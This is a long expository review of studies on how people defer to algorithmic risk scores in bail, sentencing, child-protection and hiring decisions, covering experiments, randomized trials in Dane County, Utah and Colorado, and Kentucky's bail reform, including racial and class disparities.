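When participants always saw the score, scores above their first estimates influenced them more for Black defendants than for white defendants, as in Green and Chen's experiments. Scores below their first estimates had slightly less influence for Black defendants (0.28, compared with 0.31 for white defendants), though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Both differences disadvantaged Black defendants, because participants raised their predictions for them more and lowered them less.

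The racial gap in the score's influence disappeared when the system chose when to show the score. This may be because these participants followed the score so closely, since its influence cannot differ by race if everyone adopts it. They adopted it exactly in 73.5% of the cases where it differed from their own estimate, compared with 30.5% when the score always appeared.

The reason they followed it so closely is less clear. Among participants who saw scores at random, those who happened to see fewer gave each one more weight, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". The system also introduced its advice with a warning that the participant's prediction was "likely to have high error", which could also have contributed, though participants in the random condition followed the score almost as closely without it.

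Equal influence did not produce equal error rates. Among defendants who committed no violation, participants rated 45.6% of Black defendants and 29.7% of white defendants high-risk when the score always appeared, compared with 31.9% and 13.2% when they used the system. The rate fell more for white defendants, so the racial gap grew from 15.9 to 18.7 percentage points (p = 0.07). The gap in the opposite error, rating actual violators low-risk, shrank from 12.7 to 5.0 points. Overall, the two conditions were about equally unfair.

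These false positive rates are much higher than those in Green and Chen's first experiment, but the two sets are not comparable. Noti and Chen counted any prediction above 30%, rather than 50%, as high-risk, and the violation rates in their cases differed much more by race.

The score alone had the largest racial gap in errors, and people who never saw a score had the smallest. Noti and Chen credit their system with moderating the score's gap. But participants who moved partway toward the score would end up between the two even if they did not know where the score was unfair, so this is weak evidence that anyone corrected its unfairness.

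### A failed replication

Fogliato and colleagues found no influence gap when 531 online participants judged people sentenced in Pennsylvania. Rearrest rates there were 51% for Black offenders and 37.1% for white offenders. The tool used race as an input because models without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black ones. With race included, the scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups, so the experiment tested whether people follow fair advice unequally.

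The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect, partly because it used a strict threshold for significance and partly because it collected fewer predictions than Noti and Chen's. Noti and Chen detected their gap with 220 participants making 50 predictions each, while Fogliato and colleagues had 271 participants who estimated before seeing the score, making 25 each. Fogliato and colleagues reported only whether each result met the threshold, so readers can't tell how large a gap their data would allow.

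They also screened participants much more strictly. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention check, whereas Green and Chen dropped fewer than one in ten in their first experiment. Strict screening could shrink a racial gap if inattentive people rely more on stereotypes, but neither experiment tests that.

This experiment shows that how much people appear to defer to a risk score depends heavily on the question they are asked. When participants gave probabilities, the score seemed to influence them a good deal, because they moved 37% of the way toward it on average. When the same people answered yes or no to whether the person would be rearrested, they changed only 10.2% of their answers, and their agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%.

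When the tool disagreed with their first yes-or-no answer, participants who had predicted no rearrest switched 49.8% of the time, but those who had predicted rearrest switched only 14.8% of the time. Participants saw the tool's probability and not its yes-or-no prediction, and many may not have read a figure like 35% as "no". In most disagreements the participant predicted rearrest and the tool did not, since participants predicted rearrest for 59.2% of offenders and the tool for about 30%. Seeing the score therefore seldom led people to drop a prediction of rearrest, which matters to any court that hopes scores will get more low-risk people released.

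Influence followed the same pattern, at 0.45 when the score was above the participant's estimate and 0.33 when it was below. A score 10 points above the estimate therefore raises it by 4.5 points, while a score 10 points below lowers it by 3.3. This difference can harm one group even if nobody responds to race, because estimates will rise overall for a group whose scores are more often above them and fall for a group whose scores are more often below.

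Whether the final predictions were biased depends on the standard. Among offenders who were not rearrested, participants wrongly predicted rearrest for 60.7% of Black offenders and 46.5% of white offenders. But when participants gave a Black and a white offender the same probability of rearrest, the Black offender was more likely to be rearrested. By the standard of calibration, then, participants overestimated white offenders' risk more than Black offenders' risk.

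### Judges and a poor defendant

Experiments with working judges are rare. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence one fictional defendant for a drug offense (*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, 2020). In some versions he was a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school, and in others a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions included identical risk information, which put him at moderate to high risk.

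*The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a Palo Alto University summary that quotes the article at length, gives the estimated chances of jail or prison.

| | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Better-off defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

The judges were more lenient with the poorer man when they had no risk information and harsher with him when they had it. Averaged over the two defendants, the chance of incarceration was about 53% either way, so a court that tracked only its overall incarceration rate would have missed the change.

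Skeem and her co-authors suggest that at sentencing, a judge thinking about blame may see poverty as a partial excuse, while a judge thinking about future crime may see it as a warning sign. Risk information may have shifted judges' attention from blame to risk. If so, some judges may have counted poverty twice, since some tools already use education as a risk factor.

Green and Chen's objection to comparing only decisions applies here, since the judges may have changed either their estimates of risk or the weight they gave it. It also applies to an earlier experiment with 83 law students, in which a risk assessment led to a longer sentence for a high-risk defendant and a shorter one for a low-risk defendant. The students may simply have been using the information they were given. The judges' responses are harder to defend, because identical information moved their decisions in opposite directions.

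The size of the effect is uncertain. If the judges were split evenly among the four versions, about 85 saw each one, and the 95% confidence interval for the 30-point reversal would run from roughly 10 to 51 points. The researchers had tentatively expected no such interaction, so the result needs replication more than a predicted one would. They chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was a reasonable sentence, and they warn that the effect may be weaker in a real courtroom, where judges know much more about the defendant.

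The experiment supports the idea that professionals respond unequally to the same risk information. But it varied class, not race, and used only one drug case.

### Court staff and a Black or white teenager

A similar experiment that did vary race found no difference. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, gave 309 people who worked in juvenile justice a description of Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. About four-fifths were probation officers, and 15% were judges or magistrates. Each version of the description gave Michael's race as Black or white and his risk as low, moderate, high or very high. Participants estimated how likely he was to reoffend within a year and how likely they were to order or recommend placing him away from home.

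Higher risk labels led to higher estimates of reoffending, and people who gave higher estimates were more likely to favor placement. Michael's race did not significantly change either relationship. The researchers had expected the risk label to matter more for a white teenager, because they thought bias would have more effect on decisions about a Black teenager.

The experiment could have missed a moderate racial difference, because only about 39 people read each of the eight versions of the description. The researchers also excluded 221 people who failed questions about the details of the case, and participants who had read about a Black teenager were much more likely to get his race wrong. Because the exclusions depended on which version people had read, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Since everyone saw a risk label, the experiment also cannot show whether the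 label made treatment by race more or less equal.

The study found that officials interpret the labels differently. The risk level had no simple relationship to placement decisions, even though people's own estimates of risk predicted those decisions. Two officials who both read "high risk" could have quite different probabilities in mind, so people given the same label could still be treated unequally.

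### Advice from a person instead of an algorithm

Unequal deference may not be specific to algorithms. In two experiments, participants judged schoolteachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, so neither experiment found automation bias.

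The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Researchers call this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence". Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear when the experiment was later repeated with civil servants.

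Like Green and Chen's experiments, these test whether people follow the same advice unequally. If they do, a court could not remove the effect by replacing the risk score with a probation officer's opinion. That change might make things worse, because the officer's opinion can also be biased in ways that are harder to audit.

### Hiring with biased recommendations

Employers now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to help screen job applicants, and some of the models' advice is biased. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites research by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan on résumé screening. The models they tested favored names associated with white people in 85% of cases and never favored names associated with Black men over names associated with white men.

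Wilson and other colleagues then studied how such recommendations affect people's decisions. According to *BiasLab*, people who chose candidates without AI selected them at equal rates across racial groups. People given recommendations by a racially biased AI followed them up to 90% of the time.

This experiment tests whether people follow biased advice, and the effect is large. If people without AI split their choices evenly between two groups, a 90% rate would mean the recommendations shifted 40 of every 100 choices. The 90% is a maximum, though, and the typical effect may have been smaller.

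This result does not show unequal deference, because a person who followed every recommendation, whichever group it favored, would produce the same result. To test for unequal deference, researchers would have to compare how often people follow equally strong recommendations favoring white candidates and favoring Black candidates.

The result is evidence against relying on people to correct biased advice. At the highest rate of agreement, participants rejected only about one in ten recommendations, even though they had shown no racial preference in their unaided choices. Part of the reason may be that they considered one pair of candidates at a time. Choosing the recommended candidate looks reasonable whenever the two seem about equally good, and it is hard to notice a pattern across hundreds of recommendations.

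Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested explanations of risk assessments, including counterfactual ones, which describe what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. They concluded that explanations did not improve the accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's predictions together. An explanation could show what a recommendation depends on, but an explanation of one case would not show an employer how the system treats applicants of different races. The employer would need to compare the system's recommendations across many applicants.

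## Randomized trials with a judge and with child-protection workers

Randomized trials test risk scores on live cases, unlike the experiments described so far, in which nobody went to jail or lost a child because of a participant's answer. Chance determines which cases come with a score, officials decide all of them as part of their normal work, and researchers follow what happens to the people involved. Cases with and without scores are otherwise alike on average, even in facts nobody recorded, so a difference between them too large for chance must come from the score. Few agencies have agreed to such trials.

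### One judge in Dane County

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed what they believe was the first randomized trial of a risk score in a criminal court. The trial covered first court appearances in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the interim data concern one judge. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the Public Safety Assessment's scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation from the county's grid. Nobody but the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer cases into either group.

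The judge chose between a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job or family. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lawyers received the printout too. The trial therefore measures the score's effect on the whole hearing.

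PBS Wisconsin reported on one hearing during the trial. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defense asked for a signature bond. The presiding official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and ordered the signature bond, which matched the tool's recommendation.

The interim data cover 1,891 people's first arrests in the study period. These percentages come from the published counts:

| | Without the score | With the score |
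|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The rate of signature bonds stayed steady, but some decisions shifted toward them and others away from them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the same trial, also reports the county grid's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it.

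| Judge decided against the recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Grid recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Grid recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| All cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Because of the recommendation, some defendants got cash bail and about as many others avoided it. The judge still overrode almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

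### Sex and race in the interim data

When the judge had the score, signature bonds were more common for women (83.8%, compared with 79.1% without it) and slightly less common for men (71.8%, compared with 73.6%). Imai and colleagues describe this as suggestive evidence that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The evidence is only suggestive because chance could easily produce a difference this large between the two changes.

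They found no substantial effect on racial differences. The share receiving signature bonds went from 72.7% to 73.7% for non-white defendants and from 76.6% to 75.0% for white defendants, so the gap narrowed by 2.7 points. But the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the same counts, includes anything from the gap widening by about 5 points to it narrowing by about 10. In Green and Chen's third experiment, the observed gap in detention grew by 1.6 points at most. A trial would need more than 90,000 hearings to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. The Dane County result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the unequal deference that Green and Chen found.

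### What can be known about three ways of deciding

The interim results show how decisions changed, but not whether they became more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* distinguishes two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. Nobody can observe false positives directly because of selective outcomes: when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody sees what the defendant would have done on a signature bond.

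Random assignment gets around this when the comparison is between the judge with the score and the judge without it. The share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond must be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these defendants gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive. If the first share rises, the second must fall by the same amount:

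$$FP_{\text{with}} - FP_{\text{without}} = TN_{\text{without}} - TN_{\text{with}}$$

*FP* is the share of all cases that are false positives, and *TN* is the share in which a defendant got a signature bond and committed no new crime. In Imai and colleagues' published counts, *TN* was 52.4% without the score and 53.1% with it, so false positives fell by about 0.7 points. False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points, though nobody knows the total in either group.

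That fall could easily be due to chance. By this simple calculation, the data are compatible with anything from 9 points fewer errors to 5 points more. The published analysis, which used slightly updated records and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, also found no significant change, either overall or by race or sex. It describes its estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could still have missed a modest benefit.

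The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, so its performance can only be placed between two bounds, which depend on the cases where the judge and the recommendation disagree. Suppose that in 100 cases without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 20 people on whom the grid would have imposed cash bail. Their outcomes are known. If 5 committed new crimes and 15 did not, following the grid would have removed 5 false negatives and added 15 false positives, a net increase of 10 errors.

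In another 10 cases, the judge imposed cash bail where the grid recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done without cash bail. If none would have committed a crime, following the grid would have corrected 10 false positives, leaving it with the same number of errors as the judge. If all 10 would have committed crimes, following the grid would have led to 20 more errors than the judge made. The range between these extremes is somewhat narrower in the real trial because the judge gave signature bonds to some similar defendants in the other group.

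### How the cost of each error changes the ranking

A needless cash bail (a false positive) and a new crime (a false negative) can be given different weights. Let ℓ be the loss from a false positive when the loss from a false negative is 1. In the example, replacing the judge with the grid changes the total loss by between 5ℓ − 5 and 15ℓ + 5. The judge is certainly better if ℓ is above 1. If ℓ is below 1, which one is better depends on the ten unknown outcomes.

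The trial's results follow the same pattern. For new crime, the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* finds the judge clearly better than the recommendation when ℓ is at least 1.78. The 2024 version gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime. The recommendation was not clearly better at any value of ℓ between 0.01 and 100.

Violent crime has a lower threshold partly because it is rare, so a harsher rule imposes many needless bails for each violent crime it might prevent. But someone who thinks a bad release is three times as bad as a needless detention has an ℓ of 0.33, which is below all three thresholds. For that person, we can't tell from the data whether the judge or the recommendation is better on any outcome.

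The published paper's conclusion that the tool alone is less accurate than the judge is better supported for false positives than for total errors. On new crime, the tool's recommendations would have produced significantly more false positives, but if false positives and false negatives count equally, the difference in total errors is clear only for non-white defendants.

The result also does not show that the scores themselves are worse than the judge. In the cases where the judge did not see the grid's recommendation, the grid recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time and the judge imposed it 25.2% of the time. A harsher rule will usually have more false positives, even if it ranks defendants equally well. Dane County could have kept the same scores and written a more lenient grid.

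The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the scores would help, and found a benefit only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores for missed court and new crime. Showing the scores in those cases alone would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point.

The same method can evaluate a system that the court never used. The researchers gave Llama3, an open large language model, the facts behind the PSA and asked it to choose cash bail or release for each defendant. It produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with no general difference in false negatives. Llama3 is far behind current models, and it was not given the police account or the lawyers' arguments. The test is evidence against using that model with those inputs, but it provides little evidence about what a newer model could do with the full file.

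### The final Dane County results

The interim data covered about 40% of the trial's cases. Danser and colleagues summarized the final report in January 2024, after a two-year follow-up. The full trial confirmed modest shifts toward the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

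These changes did not lead to different outcomes. New crime occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. There was also no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail itself had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If the score changed the decision in 10 of every 100 cases, always in the right direction, and 5% of those defendants responded to bail, it would prevent about half a crime per 100 cases. A trial of this size would be unlikely to detect such a small effect.

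This also shows a weakness in the definition of a correct decision. The three-way comparison counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released on a signature bond, even if that person would commit the same crime after paying bail. If bail rarely prevents crime, a judge could become more accurate by this measure without making anyone safer.

### A larger trial in Utah

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose judging decisions by what would happen under each option. They sort defendants into four groups: those who would offend only if the judge did not impose cash bail, those who would offend only if the judge did, those who would offend either way, and those who would offend in neither case. Researchers never see the same person under both options, so the method requires them to have all the information that affected the judge's decision. This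 requirement is more likely to be met in the four Utah counties they studied than in Dane County, because the Utah judges decide from an electronic file without a hearing.

The Utah trial randomized defendants, rather than cases, to have the PSA shown to judges or withheld. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. Judges were much harsher than the recommendations. The published percentages imply that, among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, judges imposed cash bail on about 80% when they did not see the recommendation and 72% when they did. The share of all defendants released without cash bail rose from 18.3% when the PSA was withheld to 23.6% when it was shown, a change far too large to be chance.

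Rearrest rates within two years were about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it. The difference is not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a rise of about 2 points. In Utah, then, showing judges the tool made them more lenient with no clear increase in crime, whereas in Dane County the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. The counties' different grids may explain part of that contrast.

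### A trial with child-protection teams

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The teams investigate about 30% of reports. The score, which resembles one that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses, rates from 1 to 20 the chance that the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. A score of 20 corresponds to a 48% chance, and a score of 15 to a 14% chance.

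The tool relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It does not use race or the new allegation. Workers were free to ignore the score, and they could already look up nearly all the information behind it.

From November 2020 to March 2022, chance determined whether a team could see a family's scores. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The trial included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on whether the agency investigated.

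| Hospital visits after the report | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |

None of the six changes is significant at the 5% level, but all are in the same direction. For injuries alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index that weights the six measures equally fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the measures in advance but not a way of combining them, and a count of visits in any of the categories gives a weaker result (p = 0.100). The evidence that the tool protected children is encouraging but needs a second trial.

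In 11% of the cases where workers should have seen a score, it was temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the comparison group, which supports the main result. But the tool had no detectable effect on repeat reports or foster-care placements, though the trial was too small to provide much evidence about placements.

### Black children with low scores

Without the tool, among children with below-median scores, teams investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Green and Chen's first experiment found no racial difference in influence when the score was lower than people's own estimates, so the Colorado result does not directly contradict it. Even if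 workers responded to low scores in the same way for Black children and others, the gap would narrow if they had started out overestimating the risk to Black children.

The trial included only 170 Black children, however, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Teams decide for a whole household and the average report lists more than two children, so those 23 children could come from only about ten families. Across all risk levels, investigations of Black children fell by 13 points, but that estimate is imprecise.

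The gaps in hospital-measured harm also shrank by 50% to 80% for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children compared with other children, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the economists later traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

### Helping without being followed

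Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. But they investigated children at nearly the same rate at every score, including high ones, with or without the tool. The total number of investigations did not change, but investigations rose among children who later had more signs of harm in hospital records and fell among healthier ones.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a team investigates 30 of 100 reported children, and 20 of the 100 are in serious danger. Without the tool, the team investigates 8 of the children in danger, and with it, 11. If the three added children have the same scores as the three they replaced, the relationship between scores and investigations stays the same. An auditor who measured only agreement with the score would conclude that the tool had no effect.

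Grimon and Mills think the score helped mainly by summarizing the family's history, which left workers more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history. The teams' notes support this, since they show that teams paid more attention to family structure and to changes in a family's circumstances when the tool was available. The gains were also concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers had expressed doubt. The explanation is plausible because workers had important information that the tool lacked. For example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse gets a low score, even though state law requires an investigation.

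A high risk also doesn't mean that another visit will help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report. Workers may have used the score to understand the danger and then considered separately whether an investigation would reduce it. They faced no penalty for disregarding the tool, so they had little of the reluctance to overrule it that McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

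Grimon and Mills go further and argue that workers with the tool did better than either would alone, a result called complementarity. The trial tested only whether they did better than workers alone, because the tool did not make the decisions for any group of families. The comparison with the tool alone relies on simulations, which suggest that forcing teams to investigate high-scoring children would have protected children less well and led to more surveillance of Hispanic and low-income families.

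### When officials learn from the scores

In all three trials, the same officials decided cases with and without a score. An official who sees scores for half of their cases may learn from them, as participants appeared to in Green and Chen's second experiment, and decide the other half differently. If the Dane County judge did so, the cases without a score would also have benefited, and the trial would understate the tool's effect.

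The Dane County analyses assume that a score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. They include only first arrests, which makes this assumption more credible because it excludes defendants whose earlier scores the judge might remember. The judge could still gradually learn from the scores what kinds of defendants are risky.

In Colorado, the reduction in harm was similar across the first three quarters of the trial and disappeared in the last. Learning should have made the two groups more alike over time, so the results from the first three quarters are some evidence against it. The disappearance could be a sign of learning, but children in the last quarter also had the least time to appear in hospital records. Grimon and Mills also checked whether children without scores did worse on days when more of the other families had scores, as they would if the tool drew attention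 away from them. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

Giving the scores to some judges or teams and never to others would prevent this kind of learning, but it would require many more officials. It is impossible with only one judge, whose own habits would be inseparable from the effect of the score. Assigning scores by team and day requires fewer officials, but families who are reported again can move from one group to the other. Grimon and Mills describe a trial at a different child-protection agency that had this problem. The pandemic also disrupted that trial, and it was too small to show whether the tool made children safer.

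## Courts before and after they adopted risk scores

Few courts have run randomized trials, but many began using risk scores on a known date, so researchers can compare decisions before and after that date. Other things may have changed at the same time, but two methods help researchers account for this.

Difference-in-differences compares the change among people affected by a reform with the change over the same period among people it did not affect. If the release rate rises from 30% to 45% in the first group and from 20% to 22% in the second, the estimated effect is 15 − 2, or 13 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

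Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Defendants who score 13 points are usually much like those who score 14, so if judges treat the two groups very differently, the likely reason is whatever the cut-off triggers. The result applies only to people near the cut-off.

### Kentucky: more lenient bail, few extra releases

Kentucky's 2011 law made judges consider each defendant's risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases were at those levels, but before the law, judges granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases, according to Albright.

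Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, The Intercept (2020) reports, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. The overall release rate rose only a little. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

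The 37-point figure helps explain how bail could become more lenient without many more people leaving jail. If releasing everyone at low or moderate risk would have added 37 points, courts were already releasing about 63% of them. Only about 31% were granted release without money bail at the first decision, so roughly half of those who got out must have paid bail or had it changed later. (This split is approximate because the two figures come from different samples.) When a judge stops requiring money from such people, they are better off, but the number released stays the same.

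Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Kentucky also replaced its points table with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so part of the decline happened under a different tool.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Most courts introduce scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed decisions. Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level before the law attached a recommendation to it. Albright used this to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone, using data from March 2011 to June 2013, when the points table did not change. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, so Albright left out the affected offenses.

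The first comparison uses high-risk defendants as the unaffected group, because the law made no recommendation for them. Relative to that group, the rate of release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. Stevenson's estimate is similar, at 13 points, so the findings on bail are largely consistent. The two studies seem to conflict only because Stevenson also reports how often defendants were released, and Albright's data leave out most of the period in which the effect faded.

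The increase was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. Judges still required money in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The data cover less than three months before the law took effect, a short period for checking whether the two groups had been following the same trend.

The second comparison measures how much more often judges granted release without money bail to defendants just below each cut-off than to those just above it.

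| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Before the law, the difference in release rates at the cut-off between moderate and high risk reflected the change of label and the longer records of people just above the cut-off. After the law, it also reflected the recommendation. The difference changed by 6.2 percentage points, which is large given that only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail.

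Some of those 6.2 points could have another cause. Before the law, judges did not have to consider the risk level, so some may have begun to hear the word "moderate" only afterwards. Albright estimates how often this happened from the other cut-off, where defendants on both sides get the same recommendation. The difference there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. If *L* is the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the recommendation is

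$$R = 6.2 - 0.20 \times L$$

Because the difference before the law was 6.5 points, *L* can be at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. *R* is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points. The recommendation therefore made lenient bail 30–40% more common in these marginal cases, compared with the 16% starting point.

That range leaves out statistical uncertainty. It is calculated as if the 80% were exact, although the 2.0-point change behind it was too small to distinguish from zero. If judges had used the risk level in only half of cases before the law, the same formulas would give a range that includes no effect from the recommendation.

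A third comparison avoids this problem by looking at the roughly 7% of cases in which someone with a score of 0 was charged with a misdemeanor. Judges could see without a score that these defendants were low-risk, so they should have learned nothing new from the label. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is stronger evidence that the recommendation itself affected judges' decisions.

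Albright cites a 2018 study by the economist Bo Cowgill, which found that crossing a cut-off between risk labels affected criminal proceedings.

### Did judges want protection from blame?

The recommendation gave judges who already knew the risk level no new information about the defendant. Albright attributes its effect to protection from blame, since a judge whose lenient decision goes wrong can point out that the legislature recommended it.

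In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

$$P_m \times c_m > P_d \times c_d$$

Here $P_m$ is the chance of misconduct if the judge does not require money bail, and $c_m$ is the blame the judge would face for that misconduct. $P_d$ is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and $c_d$ is the burden on the judge of detaining someone. If $P_d$ is 50%, $c_d$ is 1 and $c_m$ is 2, the judge requires money bail from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 25%. If the recommendation lowers $c_m$ to 1.25, that threshold rises to 40%.

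The model predicts more lenient bail for people covered by the recommendation and no change for high-risk defendants, and both happened. But the same results would also be expected if judges followed the recommendation because it was in a statute, because departing from it meant giving a reason, or because they learned from it that legislators considered a moderate risk acceptable. The results rule out the idea that recommendations only convey predictions, but they do not show that judges responded out of fear of blame. A sharper test would be to check whether judges facing a contested election responded more.

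Other research suggests that recommendations have their own effect. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines. Errors that made the recommended sentence too high or too low affected the actual sentence, even though the facts of the case were the same. In immigration detention, releases fell by half after the US government removed release recommendations from its tool, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

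### Kentucky's racial gap was mostly between judges

A March 2024 draft of Albright's paper also reported results by race, which the April 2025 version leaves out. Before the law took effect, the rates of release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk were nearly equal, at 31.2% for white defendants and 29.8% for Black defendants. Afterward, the rate rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap also appeared among defendants with identical scores. Albright's combined estimate of the difference was 8.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 15 points.

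Kentucky's judges as a group departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, but this doesn't mean that a typical judge treated the two groups differently. When Albright allowed for judges responding differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less for all defendants.

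Suppose two judges each decide 100 cases and both grant lenient bail to 30% of defendants. The first judge sees 5 Black defendants and 95 white ones, and the second sees 40 and 60. After the law, the first judge's rate rises by 20 points for both races, and the second's rises by 5. Statewide, the rate rises by 14.2 points for white defendants and 6.7 points for Black defendants, which opens a gap of 7.5 points even though neither judge treats the races differently.

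This is possible because the share of defendants who are Black varies widely across Kentucky. It is below 5% in more than half of the state's counties and above 30% in a few. For each 10-point increase in a judge's share of Black defendants, the judge's response to the law was about 4 points smaller. Stevenson had found the same pattern in releases. Once she allowed for each court's own trend, no change in racial disparities remained.

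Albright suggests that recommendations may give judges less political protection in racially mixed places. But those places are also more urban, and the link between racial mix and judges' responses was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural. Urban judges may have responded less to recommendations for reasons unrelated to race, such as habits in busier courts.

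Whatever the cause, judges' discretion made the racial gap in lenient bail wider than the recommendations would have. If judges had followed every lenient recommendation and required money from everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Getting the less responsive courts to follow the recommendations would have narrowed the gap more than training individual judges to treat Black and white defendants alike, which would have done little.

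### Virginia: a tool meant to keep people out of prison

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing rather than bail. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In July 2002 Virginia began using a risk assessment tool statewide for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses.

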